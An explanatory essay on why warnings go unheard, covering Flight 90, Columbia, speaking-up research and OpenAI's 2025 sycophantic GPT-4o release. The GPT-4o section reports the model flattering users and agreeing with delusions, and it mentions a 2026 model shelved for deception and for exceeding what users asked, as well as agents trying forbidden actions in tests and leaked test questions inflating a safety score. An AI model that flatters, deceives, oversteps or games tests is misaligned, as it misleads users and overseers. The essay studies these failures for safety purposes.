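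In a further study, 63 pilots imagined that they had made the mistake themselves and rated how well each wording would get them to correct it. Captains rated a first officer's hints, preferences and statements of obligation above commands. First officers also preferred captains to say "we need to" rather than give orders. Both groups rated requests higher when they came with a reason, and did not think the reason made them less direct.

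The captains' high rating for hints seems to conflict with the accident recordings, but the ratings show what pilots like to hear more reliably than what they would obey. These captains were reading at leisure and had already been told what the mistake was, and a hint is easy to understand when the reader knows what it refers to. The researchers also defined an effective request as one that suits the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate", which puts rude but successful commands at a disadvantage.

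Still, pilots liked the statement of obligation, and it leaves no doubt about what the speaker wants. On Flight 90, the first officer might have said, "We need to stop, the engines don't sound right." That would have been civil, and it differs from what he did say mainly in being a request.

### Challenging twice and then acting

In 1979, before Flight 90 crashed, the NTSB urged the FAA to have airlines train captains to involve their crews and train other crew members to be assertive. It did so after other accidents in which crews had communicated badly. The FAA told its inspectors to encourage this training but did not require it, and Air Florida offered none.

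Airlines now call this training *crew resource management*. It teaches crews to use all the information and skill available to them. According to *Culture, Error, and CRM*, it began in response to NASA's finding that most air crashes involved pilot error. Robert Helmreich, a psychologist who studied flight crews, describes an influential experiment in which experienced Boeing 747 crews flew a demanding trip in a simulator. Crews that communicated and coordinated poorly made many errors, including miscalculating the aircraft's weight by 100,000 pounds.

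The training includes graded assertion, in which a junior pilot learns to become more direct each time the captain fails to respond properly. For example, he might ask whether the engine readings look right, then say he is worried about them, then say the crew should stop, and finally order, "Captain, stop now." Some airlines add a rule that a pilot who has challenged the other twice without an adequate response should take control. They devised this rule partly for cases in which one pilot falls ill at the controls without the other realising.

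Graded assertion gives polite people a script, so they don't have to decide under pressure how rude to be. Captains who know the script also expect the second challenge, which should make it less insulting.

Flight 90 would have been a hard case for both methods. The takeoff run took about 45 seconds, which left little time for four grades of assertion. The first officer had objected three times by roughly 80 knots, so a two-challenge rule would have required him to act. But the captain's hand was on the thrust levers, and company rules let only the captain stop the takeoff. If the first officer had grabbed the levers, the two pilots might have struggled over the controls on an icy runway. Such a rule can work only if the airline has decided beforehand that a junior pilot may use it, which is close to what Kroll and colleagues say about overriding a superior.

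There is reasonable evidence that crew resource management training changes how crews behave, but much less that it prevents accidents. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training and found that trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved more as their instructors wanted, but the review could not establish whether it made flying safer. Fatal accidents are too rare to show whether the training prevents them, and the same is true of reporting schemes.

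Pilots still hold back warnings. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a later accident in which a first officer felt afterwards that she should have called a second time for the crew to abandon the landing, and did not know why she hadn't. The captain had 13,935 flight hours to her 2,109, and colleagues called him a "guru". The NTSB blamed a "steep authority gradient", meaning a large difference in status between the two. In another article for the Flight Safety Foundation, a researcher objects that current training assumes pilots always speak up and admit mistakes, when many don't. Kimberly Perkins, whose doctoral research analysed data from 1,600 experienced pilots at an American airline, argues that airlines could reduce this silence by teaching interpersonal skills, including psychological safety. That would mean training captains to be easier to challenge, as well as training first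 officers to challenge them.

### Columbia: the e-mail that stayed in draft

NASA engineers had two weeks to word their warnings about the space shuttle Columbia, while Flight 90's first officer had only seconds. On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam roughly two feet long broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing. As the shuttle returned to Earth on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and Columbia broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The independent Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August.

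Engineers studying film of the launch saw the strike the next day but could not see what it had done to the wing. People at NASA and its contractors made three separate attempts to get pictures of Columbia in orbit, which would have required help from the military. In one, Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, e-mailed a manager to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

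Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers in charge of the mission, tried on January 22 to find out who had a formal requirement for the pictures. She found no one, and NASA withdrew its request to the Defense Department. Nobody had asked Rocha's team, who wanted the pictures most. The board observed that this reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers would normally have to show that a shuttle was safe, but here they had to show that it was in danger before they could get the evidence they needed to find out.

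Rocha then wrote another e-mail, in which he called the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and reminded his readers of the NASA posters telling staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators that he did not want to jump the chain of command. He had raised the matter once with his manager and would defer to management's judgement.

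His team continued its analysis without pictures, using a computer model based on tests with much smaller debris. The title of one slide suggested that the test data were conservative. Near the bottom, in small type, the slide mentioned that the foam might have a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. The engineers had disclosed the difference, but a busy manager could easily miss it. The board's report included a critique of the slide by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the presentation of data.

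At the managers' meeting on January 24, a manager who had heard the team's presentation summarised it in a few sentences, leaving out most of the remaining uncertainty. He said they expected no threat to the safety of the flight. Ham, who was chairing, repeated the conclusion, and nobody objected. She had said at an earlier meeting that there was not much they could do about the foam. Anyone who disagreed on January 24 would have had to reopen a question she had just closed and ask for pictures of damage she thought nobody could repair. The board later concluded that if NASA had discovered the damage early enough, sending the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew would have been challenging but feasible.

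### Normalisation of deviance

Ham thought foam strikes were a maintenance problem, because NASA had come to treat them as one, so she apparently did not think she was suppressing a warning. Diane Vaughan's term for this is *normalisation of deviance*, an idea she developed by studying the 1986 loss of another shuttle, Challenger. NASA had kept launching shuttles although hot gas had repeatedly damaged the seals in their booster rockets.

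The process begins when people notice something that their own rules do not allow. Nothing terrible follows, and they find a technical argument for accepting it. The accepted departure then becomes the standard for judging the next one, which may be slightly worse. Nobody has to hide anything or knowingly take a reckless risk.

NASA's original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the shuttle. Yet foam came off on more than 80% of the flights for which the board had usable pictures, and staff got used to repairing the marks between missions. At least six earlier flights had lost foam from the same part of the tank as Columbia, most recently in October 2002, when a piece hit one of the booster rockets. Managers let the next flights go ahead before anyone had explained the foam loss.

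Six safe returns after foam broke off this part of the tank are weak evidence that a seventh will be safe. If each foam loss has the same chance *p* of destroying the shuttle, the chance of surviving six is (1 − *p*)⁶, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.39. By the usual statistical standard, NASA's experience could not have ruled out a nearly 40% chance of destruction each time.

The crew of Flight 90 probably reasoned similarly. The NTSB thought that watching other aircraft take off safely ahead of them had influenced the crew, and it described takeoffs with snow on the wings as "a too frequent occurrence".

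Training people to be frank can help an engineer who is worried but silent, but it does little for one who has stopped regarding foam strikes as dangerous and so has no warning to give. At an AI company, a team whose agents try something forbidden in every test may eventually log it as ordinary behaviour. A manager could guard against this by listing in advance the events that must stop a test, and by requiring someone outside the team to approve any change to the list.

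### How much of this was niceness?

In Fischer's study, captains and first officers responded to the same mistakes, but the captains mostly gave orders while the first officers hinted. If the first officers had hinted because pilots are nice people, the captains would have hinted too. In the separate comparison of male and female pilots, rank also predicted directness and gender did not. This is strong evidence that rank explains most of the softening. On Flight 90, the captain had flown about 2,300 hours in airliners and the first officer about 1,000, so the captain was not a revered expert, but only he was allowed to stop the takeoff.

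Schedule pressure was another factor. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, an account of the Flight 90 accident, mentions pressure from several sources to get aircraft moving after the airport reopened. Going back for more deicing would have meant another long wait. The tower also told the crew not to delay because another aircraft was about to land, though the NTSB found no evidence that this affected the captain's decision. NASA was trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and treating the foam as a serious danger could have delayed the following flights.

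Columbia's engineers also do not seem to have worked in a gentle place. Members of Rocha's team told the board that peers and managers might have singled them out for ridicule if they had pressed their concerns. The board added that managers who said they had not heard these concerns had missed them partly because they did not ask or listen. A kinder chair who asked on January 24 what the team was least sure about might well have heard about the missing pictures.

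Fischer's European results show a hint of the same thing. She gave the incidents to 376 pilots from three European countries and found a smaller gap between the ranks. European captains were more likely than American ones to correct a first officer gently, by just pointing out the problem, and European first officers were more likely than American ones to give commands. These written answers from a few countries can't show that the captains' gentleness made the first officers blunter, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if gentle bosses made their subordinates timid.

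Flight 90's captain was also mild-mannered. Colleagues called him quiet, and he and the first officer chatted amiably through the long wait. When the first officer asked whether to do anything special about the slush on the runway, the captain left it to him. That easygoing answer gave the first officer no idea what the captain would want to hear about during the takeoff. A pleasant manner is evidently not enough to draw out a warning, and the superior also has to ask for it and answer it.

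Conflict avoidance has fairly little left to explain, but that includes some of the hinting when danger was high. Some errors in Fischer's incidents were minor oversights, and others were serious enough to embarrass the pilot who had made them. Captains used more hints for the embarrassing errors, although they had nothing to fear from a first officer. They may have wanted to spare the other person's feelings, but they also used more commands for these errors, so some of them evidently reacted to the size of the mistake. First officers were more direct about embarrassing errors than minor ones when the danger was low, but used more hints for the embarrassing errors when it was high.

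A researcher is in the same position if she discovers, the day before a launch, that leaked test questions are behind a colleague's impressive safety score. She may be tempted to write that the numbers look a little surprising, but "We need to hold this result back, because the questions leaked" would be just as courteous.

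## Experiments on rudeness, bad news and open criticism

Accident recordings can't show what people would have said in a ruder or kinder crew. Experimenters can study this more directly by insulting some teams and not others, or by telling some groups to criticise and others not to. But they have rarely counted safety reports, and have mostly measured things that come before a report, such as whether people share what they know.

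### A rude expert in newborn intensive care

Riskin, Erez and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, tested 24 teams from newborn intensive care units in four Israeli hospitals. Each team of one doctor and two nurses treated a mannequin representing a premature baby whose condition suddenly got worse. The researchers told the teams that an expert from the United States was watching by webcam, but he was an actor following a script. He made neutral remarks to 11 teams and rude ones to the other 13, but never criticised a team's own work. He told the 13 teams before they started that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel", and partway through that medical staff like those he had seen there "wouldn't last a week" in his department.

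The baby had a dangerous bowel disease, and later a leaking tube put pressure on its heart. Three judges, who did not know which teams the expert had insulted, scored each person from 1 (failed) to 5 (excellent).

| Average score | Neutral expert | Rude expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis overall | 3.18 | 2.65 |
| Treatment procedures overall | 3.26 | 2.77 |
| Recognising the breathing trouble | 3.39 | 3.20 |
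| Recognising the pressure on the heart | 3.18 | 2.15 |

The difference for breathing trouble could easily be chance. The largest difference was for the heart problem, which came after both insults.

The judges also rated how well each person shared information and asked for help, and the insulted teams did less of both. People who shared less made worse diagnoses, and people who asked for less help carried out procedures worse. Riskin and colleagues conclude that rudeness harmed performance partly by reducing cooperation. This is plausible and is the finding closest to incident reporting, but it is less certain than the effect on performance. The experiment did not randomly assign teams to share less, and the same judges scored both diagnosis and sharing, using a single question for sharing. Poor diagnosis could also have reduced sharing, because a nurse who doesn't know what is wrong has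 less to share.

The paper's discussion section overstates the effect of rudeness. It attributes 52% of the variation in diagnosis and 43% in procedures to rudeness, and compares this with 23% for the effect of chronic sleep loss on doctors. But the 52% and 43% come from a model that also includes sharing and help-seeking, while rudeness alone explained 10% of the variation in diagnosis and 11% in procedures.

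The simple comparison of averages also treats the 72 participants as independent, although they worked in teams of three. If teammates' scores correlate at *r*, the *t* statistic should shrink by a factor of about √(1 + 2*r*). With *r* = 0.5, the *t* for diagnosis falls from 2.80 to 1.98, just short of the 2.07 needed for significance with 24 teams. The analysis of sharing and help-seeking did allow for teams, so this problem calls for caution but doesn't justify dismissing the result.

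Other trials had mostly similar results. In a second trial by the same group, teams exposed to rudeness scored 4.04 for teamwork, compared with 4.43 for the others, as quoted in *How Rudeness Affects Performance in Medicine (and probably elsewhere)* on the medical blog gutsandgrowth. The review *Kindness Isn’t Just about Being Nice* describes an experiment in which researchers assessed trainee anaesthetists during a simulated operation. Some trainees worked with a surgeon who was rude to the nurses but not to them, and 64% of these trainees passed, compared with 91% of those who worked with a polite surgeon. Those who failed with the rude surgeon mostly did so because they did not recognise internal bleeding.

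A trial with 58 American nurses had more mixed results. According to *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, a brief rude encounter made no significant difference to the teams' overall resuscitation or teamwork scores. However, 66% of the teams that experienced the rudeness made a major error with the defibrillator, and none of the other teams did. A difference in one kind of error is weaker evidence than a difference in overall scores would be, especially with so few teams.

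The expert's insults contained no useful information, so these experiments show the harm rudeness does, but not whether a harsh comment that identifies a real mistake is better for a team than no comment.

### Why people keep bad news to themselves

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment on what they called the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, volunteers who thought they were there to compare deodorants overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once for either very good or very bad news. When he walked in, nine of the volunteers with good news gave him the full message immediately, but only two of those with bad news did. Those with bad news were more likely to tell him to phone home without saying what kind of news it was.

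The people delivering the news had not caused it and had no obvious punishment to fear. If people soften a message even then, an employer that promises not to punish anyone should still expect some softening.

Researchers disagree about whom this reticence protects. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked participants to give test results to a test-taker who was secretly working with the researchers. Participants took longer to deliver bad results than good ones only if they believed they were visible to the test-taker. Bond and Anderson concluded that people hesitate in order to look caring.

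That can't easily explain the results of *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, people in every city except Madrid sent on more of the cards with good news than with bad news. Someone who posts a stranger's card has little reason to worry about how they look to the recipient. But the finders may have enjoyed passing on good news, which would produce the same difference without a reluctance to pass on bad news.

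Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked 360 students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, their average reluctance to tell was 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance strongly (standardised coefficient 0.79) and fear of blame predicted it weakly (0.12). Fear of looking bad was not a significant predictor. This suggests kindness was the main motive. But the situation was imaginary, and people who want to look caring would also say on a questionnaire that they were worried about their friend, so Dibble's result doesn't refute Bond and Anderson.

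People have more to lose at work. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting and finance. Of these, 34 had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. They most often avoided discussing the competence or performance of a colleague or boss. The table shows what they feared or believed would happen if they spoke up. Most gave more than one reason.

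| Reason for keeping quiet | People, out of 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Others would label them, for example as a troublemaker | 12 |
| It would damage a relationship | 11 |
| It would make no difference | 10 |
| Someone would retaliate or punish them | 9 |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 8 |

Only nine people mentioned punishments that a just culture rules out, such as losing a job or a promotion. One consultant said that she wasn't worried about promotion, and asked, "will I become an outcast in the family?" A disciplinary policy cannot guarantee that colleagues will still include her socially.

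Fear of spoiling a relationship also differs from niceness. One engineer avoided offending a partner in his firm because that partner gave him access to a lot of information. Concern about harming someone else is closer to kindness, but it was mixed with other motives. A consultant kept quiet about a senior colleague she thought incompetent because she did not want to hurt his feelings or look like a complainer.

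The interviews are better evidence of what reasons people have than of how common each reason is. With only 40 people, a difference between nine and eleven isn't meaningful. The interviewees were fairly young, came from part-time business classes and were recalling past events. Many of their concerns were about pay or careers rather than safety. Still, 26 of the 34 thought their colleagues also knew of the problem and were uneasy about raising it. A company therefore can't assume that someone will speak up just because many people have noticed a problem.

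In an experiment and two surveys, Morrison and others later found that feeling powerless plays a key part in why employees stay silent, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. This fits the evidence from cockpits, where rank predicted whether crew members hinted rather than spoke directly.

A supportive boss may help employees report accurately. According to The Decision Lab, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed over 300 employees of a large public utility in the 1980s. Those who trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor's communication supportive were less likely to distort the information they passed upwards. Employees who were unsure what their role required distorted it more.

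### Telling people to criticise

Many managers ban criticism in brainstorming sessions because they think people who fear judgement will keep their ideas to themselves. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested the opposite rule in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*. They gave 91 groups of five students in California and Paris 20 minutes to suggest ways to reduce traffic congestion. Some groups got only the task. Others were also told to produce many ideas, say whatever came to mind and not criticise. A third set got the same instructions as the second, except that they were told to "debate and even criticize each other's ideas".

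| Average number of ideas | Task only | "Do not criticise" | "Debate and criticise" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per group, during the discussion | 17.9 | 21.2 | 23.1 |
| Per person, including ideas written down afterwards | 5.8 | 6.9 | 7.4 |

The groups told to debate produced clearly more ideas than those given only the task. But they had also been told to produce many ideas, which could explain much of the difference. The fairer comparison is with the groups told not to criticise. The debating groups had about 9% more ideas than these on both measures, but only the difference per person was statistically significant, and only when the researchers combined the data from the two countries.

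Inviting criticism therefore helped only slightly, at best. The result is more useful as evidence against the fear that criticism silences people, since the groups invited to criticise produced at least as many ideas as those protected from criticism. Nemeth and colleagues suggest that "permission removes the personal dimension and thus the possible affront", meaning that a person who objects is just doing what the organiser asked. However, the researchers counted ideas without grading them, and the students had no boss in the room and nothing at stake.

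Some organisations try to guarantee criticism by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group whatever their own view. Charlan Nemeth, who also led the traffic study, describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people who all favoured a low award for the victim in an injury case discussed the sum by computer. The messages they saw were scripted. In some groups, one member argued for a high sum, either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

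She made the same arguments in both versions. People who thought she meant them listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while people who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their own position.

In the second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, used three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one believed her own argument and that another did not, but did not know what the third believed. None of the three, including the one known to be sincere, led people to produce more or better solutions to a management problem, but a dissenter whom the experimenter had not asked to play the role did.

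This is a reason to doubt Kroll and colleagues' proposal for critics whose job is to think about the worst case, because colleagues may discount what such critics say. But Nemeth measured how dissent affects listeners' thinking, not whether groups caught a dangerous mistake. Her dissenters also always spoke, because they were working for the experimenter. In a real meeting, an official role might give a worried but timid engineer the excuse she needs to speak.

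Researchers distinguish *task conflict*, which is disagreement about the work, from *relationship conflict*, which is personal friction. Nemeth and colleagues cite a study by Karen Jehn and Elizabeth Mannix that followed teams over time outside the laboratory. The high-performing teams had little relationship conflict, high trust and respect, and norms of open discussion.

Meta-analyses, which pool many such studies, are less encouraging about disagreement. In 2003 Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart found that task conflict and relationship conflict were both associated with worse team performance. In 2012 Frank de Wit and colleagues pooled more studies and found that relationship conflict was still linked to worse performance, but that task conflict had almost no link with performance on average. That link was more favourable in teams where task conflict did not tend to come with relationship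 conflict. These are correlations, and teams may quarrel because they are failing. Even so, the findings don't support encouraging more argument regardless of the consequences, and they are a good reason to keep arguments about the work from becoming personal.

### Can a team feel too safe?

*The limits of psychological safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) argues that a moderate amount of psychological safety improves performance of routine tasks but a high level harms it. It also argues that collective accountability, meaning that members feel jointly answerable for results, can offset the harm. Its five studies include supervisors' ratings of 474 employees in 11 companies, appraisals of 301 nurses at one hospital, and reports by secret shoppers at a retail chain.

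Cappelli says in Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace* that a hospital, for example, does not want a nurse to try something new when she gives a patient medicine. He suggests that very high psychological safety may distract people from routine work, or may mean that they expect no serious consequences for doing it badly. The second possibility amounts to low standards. Edmondson and Kerrissey distinguish low standards from psychological safety, but employees filling in a questionnaire may not.

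The statistical evidence for a decline is disputed. One way to test for it is to fit the curve

performance = *a* + *b* × safety + *c* × safety²

If performance rises and then falls, *c* must be negative, but *The Limits of Psychological Safety*, a critique by Psych Safety, points out that *c* was positive for six of the seven outcomes. Eldor and her colleagues relied mainly on a more flexible method, but in the three studies that give a figure, the decline began at or above the 97th percentile of psychological safety, which leaves about 14 people in a sample of 474. The predicted effect of accountability appeared for only one of four outcomes. Psych Safety sells training in psychological safety, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone with the paper can check these specific criticisms. Psych Safety also concedes that the study of shops is the strongest of the five. In shops with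 low accountability, more psychological safety went with worse service and lower productivity.

*When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* (Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues, 2022) also found that accountability matters. The study followed 545 New York City public schools over three annual surveys, with more than 170,000 teacher responses. According to Psych Safety's piece of the same title, schools with more psychological safety were less likely to meet their federal performance target, while schools where teachers felt more accountable were more likely to. The best combination was relatively low safety with high accountability.

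The "low" level was 2.6 on a four-point scale, so few of these schools can have been fearful places, and the result doesn't show that frightening teachers would help. The target also depended on pupils' test results, and teachers work mostly alone. Neither research team counted errors or reports, and neither a school's test results nor a shop's sales show whether staff admit their mistakes.

### Civil tone with expected criticism

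The evidence supports combining a civil tone with a clear expectation that people will criticise the work. Rude remarks made medical teams worse at their jobs and less likely to share information, while an instruction to criticise did students no apparent harm. Politeness alone is not enough, because people soften bad news even when nobody threatens them. The evidence on accountability supports the same conclusion but is weaker, since it comes from surveys and disputed curves.

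None of these experiments directly tested the combination of a polite leader and an expectation of objections. Researchers could do so by giving teams a polite or a rude leader, telling half of each group that the leader expects objections, planting a fault in the work, and counting how many people report it. For now, the case for the combination rests on piecing together results from separate experiments on medical simulations, traffic jams, and passing on a message to phone home.

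A manager at an AI company could still act on it with little effort. Before a launch, she could ask everyone who tested the model what worries them most about it, and thank them for their answers. This makes criticism part of the job without asking anyone to argue for something they don't believe. Telling people later what she did about their worries would probably also help, as with hospital error reports.

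## The 2025 GPT-4o release: testers' unease against good numbers

Before OpenAI launched a new version of GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its testers said that something about the model bothered them. The company launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

The model was an update to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used by default at the time. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. AI researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Besides annoying users, a sycophantic model may agree with their delusions or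 encourage rash decisions.

By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated April 29, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term user feedback and did not mention its testers. It gave a fuller account of what had happened three days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

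### How the update passed its review

OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and making the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update it added a rating based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new rating probably rewarded flattery. Several other changes were made too, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main rating, which had limited flattery.

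The company then checked the update in several ways before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
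| A/B test | Clicks, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI's staff call the hands-on testing a "vibe check". None of the other checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

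OpenAI therefore had to decide whether "the subjective flags of the expert testers", as it called them, were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It went ahead because users in the trial had liked the model. A week after the release, OpenAI wrote that this was "the wrong call".

### Where the warning failed

The testers got further along the chain from event to report than most of the people in hospitals and cockpits who stayed silent or only hinted. They noticed something, thought it worth mentioning and mentioned it, and the people deciding on the launch knew about it. But the warning was vague and had no number attached, and nothing in the review process required those people to stop the launch.

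Accounts differ on how vague the testers' unease was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a more specific account. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said that the update felt off because it prolonged conversations too much and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had created a channel on Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss the model's sycophancy.

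Both versions could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but told the people deciding on the launch only about a problem with tone, leaving out the most useful word in the warning. It is also possible that each side remembers the warning in a way that suits it. The employees were speaking months later, when they knew what had gone wrong. OpenAI's decision looks more excusable if the testers were only mildly worried, and the word "slightly" is OpenAI's own summary of what several people said.

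### Mild testers or a bad decision rule?

"It feels slightly off" sounds a lot like the first officer of Air Florida Flight 90 saying "that don't seem right, does it?" The testers could have said, "This model flatters people, and we should hold it until we have measured how much." That would have told the decision-makers what to do next, and it might have persuaded them to do it.

Still, the decision rule was probably more at fault than the testers' wording. OpenAI describes only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. Even its tests for deception and made-up facts mostly served to track progress. A blunt tester would still have had only an opinion to set against measurements, and no authority to stop the launch.

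An earlier, more specific warning had also failed. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, who spoke to people who had worked on the model. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on users' preferences could make the model unsafe. They had identified the cause, but engineers kept using those preferences because the results with users were so good. The report doesn't include how forcefully the staff gave this warning or to whom.

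OpenAI also misread its trial. If testers suspect that a model flatters people, the news that people like it should not reassure anyone, because people would like a flattering model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the testers' unease made it 20% likely that the update was too flattering. Suppose also that users prefer a flattering update in 90% of trials and a sound one in 60%. After a successful trial, the probability that the update is too flattering is

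(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

so the good result should have made OpenAI slightly more worried. The offline scores were no better as reassurance, since none of them measured the thing the testers had noticed.

On the day OpenAI published its second account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) similarly concluded that the biggest miss was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks. But this is easier to say afterwards. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, observes that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. Testers can end up doubting their own impressions. If they feel uneasy about most updates, a company that stops each time will release almost nothing. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it has not said how often testers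 had doubts about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the testers' doubts deserved.

A company can act on testers' unease without giving every tester a veto. It could pause the release for a few days while someone turns the suspicion into a test. For this update, somebody could have asked both the old and new versions about twenty terrible business ideas and counted how many each one praised. The delay would have done little harm, because the update was meant to improve a product that people were already using. Instead, the testers had to prove there was a problem, much as the Columbia engineers who wanted pictures of the shuttle had to.

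OpenAI writes "we decided" throughout and does not say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts, or whether anyone argued against it. Not naming anyone is a lenient way to describe an honest mistake, and it may make other staff more willing to admit theirs. But outsiders can't tell whether the person who decided spoke to the testers or just read a line in a summary. Neither account gives any sign that the testers held back out of fear or to spare a colleague's feelings, though a company would be unlikely to publish that even if it knew.

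### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its review, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some users try updates early. Most importantly, it promised to block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or bad personality if "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" pointed to them, even when user trials looked good.

The rollback solved only part of the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths. The April update was in use for only a few days, so these cases should not be attributed to it, but they are a reason to take complaints like the testers'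 seriously.

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the main GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also trained the model using a sycophancy score, so it may have learned to do well on this kind of test in particular, but the drop is large.

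OpenAI was slower to test for a closely related risk, emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. In May it had admitted that its research on this was not yet part of its launch process. Its standard tests still didn't cover emotional reliance when it launched GPT-5, so it had again released a model without measuring a problem that its own staff were studying. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, gives results from new tests run on the August version after its release. That version gave acceptable answers in about 51% of the cases on emotional reliance and 27% of those involving signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. An updated model scored 98% and 93%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these are not typical failure rates.

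There is better evidence that bad behaviour can now stop a launch. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model must go through before the company's own staff use it. The same month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the reasons included high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for. This is a real change from spring 2025, when OpenAI's tests for deception were seldom grounds for blocking anything.

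The harder part of OpenAI's promise was to stop a launch when testers are uneasy even though the numbers look good. Blocking a model because it failed a deception test would not settle whether OpenAI has kept that part, because a failed test is a bad number. To show that it would act on unease alone, OpenAI would have to describe a launch it delayed because of testers' impressions.

The pressure to please users continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and linked to a memo that aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to the report that Low reposts, chief executive Sam Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped cause the problems in April. OpenAI says it has changed its training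 so that user feedback does not carry too much weight. Executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay the GPT-5.2 model to improve it, though the report doesn't present that as a dispute about safety.

The Model Behavior team also lost some of its independence. In August 2025 OpenAI moved its roughly 14 researchers into Post Training, the larger group that improves models after their initial training, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. The researchers may now be able to fix a model's manner while it is still in training, but they report to the head of the group whose work they may need to criticise.

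### What staff say about manners at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, joined the company in May 2024 and left about a year later. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) he describes an ambitious, secretive company with a strong "bias to action" that had grown from about 1,000 people to over 3,000 in a year. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex existed before the company decided to launch one. Leaders rose mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out, and "the best ideas do tend to win". Executives regularly joined in discussions on Slack. He thought everyone he met was trying to do the right thing.

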